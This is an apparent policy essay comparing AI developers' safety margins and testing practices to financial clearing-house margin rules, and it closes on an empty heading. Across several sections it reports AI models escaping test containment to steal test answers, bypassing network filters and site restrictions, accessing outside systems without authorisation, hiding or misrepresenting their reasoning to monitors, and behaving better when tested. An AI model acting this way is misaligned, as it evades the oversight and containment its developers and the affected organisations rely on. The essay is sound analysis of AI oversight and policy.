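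Rivals' weaker safeguards do not justify loosening protections against a model escaping its developer's control. Weaker containment at another company would not have made the Hugging Face breach less harmful. A clause about rivals could reasonably cover filters against misuse but exclude containment, yet OpenAI's clause applies to all the risks it tracks, including AI that improves itself. The clause's condition about overall risk should rule out its worst uses, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

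OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards, like the US rule that tied margins on stock futures to those on options. If the least careful developer's filters stop half of all attacks, OpenAI's could fall to just above half. A newcomer whose filters stop 30% would lower the minimum again. The EU also cited competitors when it relaxed its margin rules in 2016, but it attached fixed requirements that did not depend on what those competitors did next. Anthropic's promise to match rivals with strong safeguards avoids this decline, though it lapses as soon as one of them falls short.

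OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer can hold back alone, at least for a few weeks after a serious incident. They are weaker evidence that it would do so for months while a rival released better models. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

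## Has competition cut the testing and safeguards behind AI releases?

A developer can test its models less without changing its safety framework, and it can also do more than the framework requires. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. OpenAI reportedly gave its safety testers far less time than before, and Google and xAI released models before publishing safety documents for them. But OpenAI also stopped work on its most capable models twice in 2026, and said that doing so hurt it competitively.

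### From six months to a few days

The most direct evidence that competition has cut testing comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and other groups now had only days to assess new models. GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months. One current tester called the new pace "reckless", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

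The newspaper's sources said testing was short because OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The article identifies the model that testers had only days to examine as o3, which reasons at length before answering.

This testimony is anonymous, and testers may not know why managers chose a release date. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. That could be true, because the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a company does. If 20 people each hold 10 test conversations a day for 120 working days, they hold 24,000 in all. An automated tester that holds 5,000 a day passes that total in five days. But it may still miss dangers it wasn't set up to look for, and a five-day schedule leaves people little time to follow up an odd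 result.

Automation also doesn't fully explain the sources' complaints, which were about less thorough testing and too few resources as well as shorter deadlines. It seems likely that OpenAI cut the testing of some models, partly because of competition from rivals. How much protection this removed is unknown.

### Models that arrived before their safety documents

Several major releases came without a system card or its shorter form, a "model card", or without new test results.

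| Release | Safety document | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| Google's upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | No new risk evaluation at launch | Tests of the earlier model still applied |

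Google's upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher recounts that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, then added that the company had run additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, infers that users had been using an unannounced model for seven days.

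A company that publishes its report late may still have tested the model on time. The delay does some harm, because outsiders can't check the company's reasoning while people are already using the model. Competition is a suspected cause, since a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to release first and write the report afterwards, but neither Google nor xAI appears to have blamed its rivals.

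One week after xAI set a 50% limit on lying by its models, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that it exempted from the limit and that scored 71.9%. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with coding models, which often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first the company rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but gave it the rating because it could not rule the possibility out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back the full access that would have let other companies' software automate the model at scale, and limited the riskiest security uses to vetted professionals.

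These measures protect against people who misuse the model, but the dispute concerns protections against the model itself, in case it deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such protections at the High level and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report, according to Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

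Several outside researchers, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. This criticism seems fair, because a company that interprets its own rule only when it has to follow it will naturally prefer the convenient reading.

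OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did and limited access. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked that capability. A cautious assumption about autonomy would have required the disputed safeguards.

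The question came up again in July, when two other OpenAI models worked for days on their own to break into Hugging Face. In a follow-up article that month, Nolan reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had asked where the safeguards were now. The breach means that, within about five months, OpenAI could no longer rely on its models lacking long-range autonomy, though it does not prove that the February model had that autonomy.

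Competition gives OpenAI a plausible motive. The company wanted to regain its lead in AI coding, and it published results in which the model beat rival models, including Anthropic's. But no document or witness has linked that aim to the decision about safeguards. California law already required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

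### What employees say

Employees have blamed competition more openly than their companies have in release documents. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment), resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another researcher who left OpenAI said that even a responsible developer faces rivals who can cut corners, which "pushes all to speed up". Felstead (2026) quotes both in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

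In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real but believed the company was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Some staff who remain at AI developers have asked for a collective slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" and wrote that developers had to coordinate to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

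These statements are good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to move quickly, but weaker evidence of what the companies did, because none includes an example of a test that a company dropped or a safeguard it removed.

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Employees who knew what releasing the companies' strongest models would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But these fears were about decisions the executives had not yet made. Mills also reports that both companies have much more powerful models than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release, so for the moment they were holding back products they could have sold.

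OpenAI responded to the employees' concerns by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to resign publicly or talk to a reporter, so their accounts may not represent the whole staff. But they can see schedules and test results that outsiders cannot. Many also own shares in their companies and stand to lose money if safety concerns delay a product, which makes their complaints harder to dismiss.

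### Why OpenAI stopped work in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the strongest evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The first followed the Hugging Face breach in July, in which OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before resuming it.

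The two-week pause OpenAI announced on 18 August applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. OpenAI cited both the breach and the evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to on 7 August.

The company also widened its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training runs with tools. Monitoring now had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they had to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, one of the few published figures for the resources a developer puts into a safeguard. Part of the monitoring relies on the model's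 written reasoning, which does not always reflect the model's real aims (Fortune, 2026).

The second pause began with a model that was supposed to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web. On 20 September, the model found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. An alert appeared within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

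OpenAI had argued that the run was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system against further attacks. Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI planned to retrain the model involved in a new run instead of continuing the old one.

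OpenAI paused training in August, even though Anthropic had just argued that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, which it described in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's decision suggests that it does not always match its least cautious competitor.

Other pressures favored more caution. Senators were investigating the Hugging Face breach, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes calls from lawmakers and technical experts for a slowdown. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the August pause. If he is right, competition for staff can increase the safety margins that competition for customers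 reduces.

Both pauses followed failures, so they show how OpenAI reacted to an incident, not whether its buffer had been wide enough beforehand. Similarly, a clearing house that raises margins after a crash may have been charging too little before it. After the August pause, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after finding that the model might be Critical and two days after confirming the rating. Without the original release date, outsiders can't tell how long the pause delayed the release, if at all.

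Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that the company "will not put the world in harm's way" to realise the technology's benefits (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Freedman was less certain and expected the length of future delays to depend partly on market pressure.

### Does competition produce better-behaved models?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also rewarded companies for building better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that takes a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model scores the results. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025 for Anthropic's models, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress. Leike,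 now at Anthropic, said that developers finally had "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score they could improve step by step.

There is a commercial reason to expect this, since a business that lets an AI model edit its files or answer its customers wants one that follows instructions and accurately reports what it has done. Tsoy's model of firms that build products on a shared language model leads to a similar prediction for risks that affect customers.

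However, the evidence for competition's role is thin. Rinehart treats xAI as an exception to the improvement, although it faces the same rivals as the other companies. Better research tools could also have improved the scores without competition. And when developers use a test to guide their work, models may improve more on the test than elsewhere. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A falling score would then overstate the improvement.

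Total harm can rise even if models misbehave less often. If a model misbehaves half as often but people give it ten times as many tasks, incidents rise fivefold. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend might not continue as models become more capable, and the Hugging Face breach came about three months after his article. Still, the improvement in 2025 counts against the claim that competition makes every aspect of safety worse. It fits the narrower claim that companies compete on the kinds of safety that help sell a product.

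### Four explanations for shorter testing

A developer might cut testing because a rival is about to release a model, because it has learned from earlier models where to look for problems, because software now does the work, or because it believes a particular model is less dangerous. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Cause | When testing time should shrink | Problems that users find later |
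|---|---|---|
| Competition | When a rival's launch is close | More |
| Learning | Gradually, most for models similar to earlier ones | The same or fewer |
| Automation | When new testing tools arrive, whatever rivals do | The same or fewer |
| Lower risk | For weaker or more restricted models | The same |

Lower risk is the least convincing explanation for the change between GPT-4 and o3. A clearing house can safely reduce its margin when a market becomes calmer, but o3 was more capable than GPT-4, so its testers had reason to look harder. Learning and automation are plausible explanations, and so is competition, since OpenAI had many more serious rivals in 2025 than when it was testing GPT-4.

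Two reported testing times are too little evidence to tell these causes apart. A researcher would need the planned and actual length of testing for many models, the staff hours and computing power used, and the dates on which managers changed the plan. If managers repeatedly shortened tests within days of a rival's announcement, that would be strong evidence that competition was the cause.

Problems found after release would show whether the shorter tests had missed more, much as margin breaches show whether a clearing house has collected too little. Researchers would have to adjust for use, because 100 million users will find more faults in a model than one million will. It would be fairer to give the same outside team equal time with each model after its release and count the serious faults that the developer had missed.

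Even with good records, finding out whether competition has cut testing would take time. Suppose testing normally lasts 30 days, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a rival's approaching launch cuts it by 5 days. A study would need about 63 releases close to a rival's launch and another 63 at other times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One company would need years to release that many major models, so several companies would have to share their records. Internal messages about a changed deadline might show much sooner whether competition cut testing in an individual case.

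### What customers can see

Exchanges publish their margin requirements, so traders can compare them. In the early 1990s, anyone trading Nikkei futures could see that the margin was 30% in Osaka and about 15% in Singapore. These figures did not show whether either margin was adequate, but a cautious trader could at least ask why Singapore's was so much lower.

Someone choosing between two AI models has no such number. Customers can compare prices and speed, and they soon notice if a model invents facts, deletes the wrong file or refuses reasonable requests. They can't see how long a company tested its model or how well it could contain the model during training. The September escape happened in a training run, which customers couldn't see. Even the victims may learn of an incident late. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026,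 and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot.

AI customers can reward less testing or weaker safeguards without knowing it. A trader who picks an exchange for its lower margin requirement knows what attracted them, but an AI customer may prefer a model because it came out first or refuses less often, and that may be the model whose developer tested it less. Even a customer willing to pay more for safety would struggle to tell which model is safer.

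Customers did respond to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In early 2026, the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. Some consumers evidently liked that the company had turned down business on principle, though downloads may not lead to lasting revenue. The refusal was also public and took no technical knowledge to understand. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause at about the same time, but its app still reached the top.

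## Could a legal minimum hold AI developers' safety margins up?

No law in the EU or the US specifies how wide an AI developer's safety margin must be. Financial margin rules usually fix either a level, such as 15% of the value of a stock future, or a method of calculation, such as 99% confidence over two days. Most AI rules instead require a developer to write and follow a safety policy, so the developer chooses its own margin.

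| Rule | What it fixes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly the developer's own policy, plus some testing methods and a minimum for security | Voluntary, but regulators can enforce the law behind it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own policy | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's own policy | Takes effect in January 2027 |
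| US federal law | Nothing yet | Drafts and bills only |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Companies that don't sign must comply another way, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

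The Code's safety section, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a safety margin. For the main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may continue developing the model or release it only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for improvements after the tests, abilities that the testers failed to draw out, and safeguards that might fail.

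The chapter gives no amount or formula for any of these. Two companies with identical models could leave margins of 3 and 20 points on the same test, and each call its own margin appropriate. But they would have to describe their margins to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, which could ask why one was so much smaller.

A few passages are more specific. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as a suitable time for most evaluations, far more than the few days that OpenAI's testers reportedly had for o3. Testers must also be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. The security requirement comes closest to a fixed level, because a developer's protections must be designed to withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack.

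The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different risk. The developer can then skip independent outside testing for the risk being compared. A model already on the market when the Code appeared can serve as the reference without going through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

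The developer must know the reference model in detail, so it usually can't use a rival's closed model to justify its own. OpenAI's clause about rivals has no such restriction. But small increases in capability don't count if they add no material risk, and the text appears to allow a chain of comparisons. If each of ten successive models scored 2% higher than the last, the tenth would score 22% higher than the original.

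Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice".

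The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, though lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. The following month it asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. It does not appear to have fined either company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter's complaint that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

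### State laws and federal drafts

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes.

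SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without breaking this rule. The law makes it riskier for a developer to ignore a written promise, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the developer to promise less.

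New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a minimum level, though one expressed in words, by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop this ban, bring the law close to California's, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois, but that it is now time for "more serious and binding regulation".

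Congress has produced several proposals but no law. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, though Trahan is a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill described in Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), followed in July.

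In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models could support a real minimum if the law also defined "unsafe". But a federal law that required only a written policy and stopped states from requiring more would cap state protections.

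In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws, though it could lead to a federal standard.

### A common method of calculation

A regulator could tell developers how to calculate their margins, as regulators do for clearing houses. A simple formula for one dangerous ability would be

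margin = threshold − test score − elicitation gap − expected progress

The elicitation gap is how many points a more determined effort would add to the score. Expected progress is how many points the model will probably gain before its next test. The imaginary company in the first section had a threshold of 60% and a score of 45% that more effort would have raised to 57%. If the model improves by 2 points a month and the next test is three months away, the margin is 60 − 45 − 12 − 6 = −3 points, so the company needs stronger safeguards now. If it ignored the elicitation gap, it would report a margin of 9 points.

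Developers can measure test scores today. Outside testers with a fixed budget could estimate at least part of the elicitation gap, and earlier models give a rough idea of progress, though a new training method may cause a jump. The threshold is the least certain part, because nobody can reliably say which test score corresponds to a serious real-world danger.

Regulators also can't back-test against catastrophes. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's annual risk of causing one is below 1% would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe. Regulators could instead check the elicitation estimates. A developer would state the highest score it thought anyone could get from its model, and each higher score outsiders later achieved would count as a breach.

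### Parity between developers

A parity rule would require similarly dangerous models to have similarly strong safeguards, much as US law ties margin on stock futures to margin on options. To compare two companies' models, a regulator would have to run the same capability tests on both, then give the same team of attackers equal time to defeat each one's safeguards. This is feasible today for filters against misuse, although the results go out of date as attackers find new methods. Comparing containment during training is much harder because the companies' computer systems may have little in common.

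The regulator would also have to choose whose safeguards set the standard. Suppose five developers' filters stop 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 60% of attacks. A minimum equal to the weakest filter would change nothing. A minimum equal to the middle value, 95%, would force two developers to improve. But if the minimum moved with the industry and the three best developers relaxed their filters to 90%, the middle value would fall to 90%. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the minimum at 95%, but the minimum would then no longer be a parity rule.

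### A buffer for emergencies

An AI law could copy the buffer that EU clearing houses may use up when margins jump. It might require 20 business days of testing plus a buffer of ten more, and let a developer skip the extra ten only in an emergency defined in advance. For example, hospitals under attack by an AI system might urgently need a stronger model to find flaws in their software. A competitor's product launch would not qualify, so the law would not allow an exception like OpenAI's clause about rivals.

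The law would have to fix the basic testing period as well. If it only added 50% to whatever period a company chose, the company could cut that period from 20 days to 12 and comply by testing for 18. Companies can already count testing days, staff hours and the share of activity they monitor, but these measure effort rather than safety, so a company could spend 30 days on undemanding tests. Someone outside the company would also have to declare the emergency.

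An emergency release should be reversible. For example, the developer could give access only to vetted defenders and keep the ability to withdraw it. A clearing house can rebuild its buffer after a crisis, but a developer can't recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are on the internet.

### Recognising foreign developers

The Code of Practice framework covers companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU could let foreign developers follow their home country's rules instead if those were equally strict. In 2016, a similar offer persuaded US clearing houses to accept two-day margins on their members' own positions.

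US law currently contains little that the EU could recognise. A developer can comply with SB 53 by following a weak framework, so compliance doesn't show that its safety margin is wide enough. Regulators on both sides would have to test the same models and compare which ones they would allow. The AI Office can demand access to models for this testing, but no US federal law gives an agency the same power.

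Recognition also matters only to companies that want European customers. A developer could sell an older model in Europe and keep its best one for other markets or its own researchers. If that model escaped during training, the damage could still reach Europe.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers could also agree on a minimum among themselves, as OpenAI suggested in November 2026. In the US, that might be illegal under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering any justification.

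*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output. It considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a danger test, and others stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, but then none can rely on the others to pause. The risk is greatest if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold up another's product. The commitments and checks that make a pause reliable also provide evidence that the companies have an agreement.

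Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. When an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

An agreement on how to test models should be less risky than one on when to release them, because companies that share a test can still choose their own release dates. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rivals directly about security.

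On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down together and wrote that some of their discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. OpenAI soon said it would not wait for an exemption and confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

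Four subscribers sued the companies on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They seek triple damages, so the companies would owe $600 million if 20 million subscribers had each lost $10.

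A legal minimum would largely avoid this problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Congress could also protect some private agreements. An existing law requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow, temporary exception for pauses linked to a specific danger.

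Regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in early 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* proposes a protected category for AI safety work. But the Trump administration criticized large AI companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

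### Objections to a legal minimum

Safety has no agreed unit, so a law can't require an AI developer to maintain a set total amount of it. But a law can set minimums for parts of safety that do have units, such as days of testing, the budget of an attacker that security must withstand, or the share of attacks that a filter stops. Developers may then neglect whatever the law leaves out, but the minimums still limit how far each measured part can fall.

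Rules can also go out of date quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold between reviews. The law could set out the method and let a regulator update the numbers, but even that can be slow. The 2013 wording of the EU's rules against procyclicality was still in force twelve years later.

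Some critics suspect that large developers want rules to keep out smaller rivals. David Sacks, a critic of AI licensing, said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) gives the reply that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Fixed costs do take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Testing that costs $10 million is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. But large developers don't always welcome regulation. According to Axios, a New York legislator pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

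SB 53 protects small companies by applying its main duties only to developers with high revenue, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. A minimum based on a model's capabilities would hold equally risky models to the same standard, and governments could reduce the burden by paying for some of the testing.

A legal minimum is harder to apply to developers in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A minimum testing period or security standard delays developers much less than an open-ended pause, so his objection applies less to it, but a country could still gain by having no minimum. The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but has so far failed to persuade Trump.

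Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case, because users can remove their safeguards and no regulator can withdraw every copy. They also lower one of the EU Code's standards, since a developer has no security duties under the Code for a model that is less capable than one available for download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But it also covers the Code's specific requirement to isolate a model so that it can't copy itself out of the company's systems. More models will qualify for the exemption as open-weight models improve.

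A minimum for the leading closed models can still delay misuse. If open models are six months behind, strong safeguards on the closed models could keep a new ability to break into computer systems away from most attackers for about six months, while defenders use it to find and fix flaws in those systems.

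## Could outsiders check safety buffers that developers do not disclose?

Outsiders can catch a clearing house that promises 99% coverage and delivers less, because ordinary market moves test its margin every day. AI developers make no comparable promise, and the worst failures they guard against have not happened yet.

### Why a margin is checkable

A margin set at 99% confidence should be breached on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days, so ten breaches are a warning sign. If breaches were independent, a margin that really covered 99% of days would be breached ten or more times in only about one year in 4,000. A margin that covered 96% of days would be breached that often in more than half of all years.

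Clearing houses publish the results of such tests every quarter, under a disclosure framework agreed by central banks and securities regulators. The results include the number of breaches over the past twelve months, the number of observations and the size of the shortfalls. A clearing house with 200 accounts has 50,000 observations in a year, so it should report about 500 breaches at 99% coverage and 1,000 at 98%. Outsiders can compare the reported breaches with these figures without the clearing house's permission, though the comparison is less exact than it looks because breaches cluster in crashes.

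Supervisors see more than the public does. EU law requires a clearing house to get their approval before it makes a significant change to its margin model. If a clearing house drops a crisis year from its data, as in the first section's example, traders see only a lower margin, but a supervisor who has to approve the change can ask why. Smaller changes do not need the same approval, so a clearing house could still lower its margin through a series of small changes.

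ESMA's *Draft RTS on Margin Transparency requirements* (2026) would let clearing members look more closely at the margin model too. A clearing house would have to explain to them how the model works, which confidence level, liquidation period and look-back period it uses, and what the clearing house adds to the margin the model calculates. It would also have to share back-testing results and describe events that could make the model's assumptions fail.

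After a consultation in 2025, ESMA dropped two items from its first proposal. Clearing houses would no longer have to disclose where their prices and other data come from and how often they update them. They also would not have to share the results of sensitivity tests, which measure how much the margin changes when a setting changes. Clearing houses had objected that detailed disclosure would expose their intellectual property, raise their costs and invite misreading. ESMA also noted that members and their clients had not identified either item as important, though they had asked for enough detail to replicate the margin calculation.

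Losing the sensitivity tests makes thin margins harder to find. In the example, such a test could have revealed that a quarter of the margin depended on one crisis year. Members can still use a simulation tool to see what margin their positions would need, but they cannot tell from the result which setting produced it. The tests matter less for ESMA's main aim, which was to help members predict margin calls.

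### Why AI has no breach count

If one developer would cause a catastrophe once every hundred years on average and another once every ten, both will probably have the same record after a year, with no catastrophes. Confirming even a 1% annual risk would take about 300 model-years, by the previous section's calculation.

Lesser incidents are more common, but the number reported depends on how thoroughly the developer searches. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic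 then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

A company that had searched less would have reported three incidents, and one that had not searched would have reported none. A low count can therefore come from a safe developer or an inattentive one. A clearing house is much less likely to overlook a breach, because anyone can compare market prices with the margin.

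Tests just before release can also miss serious dangers. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may do its worst damage while only its developer is using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, as if prices moved less on the days a clearing house picked for its back-test. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development.

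### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

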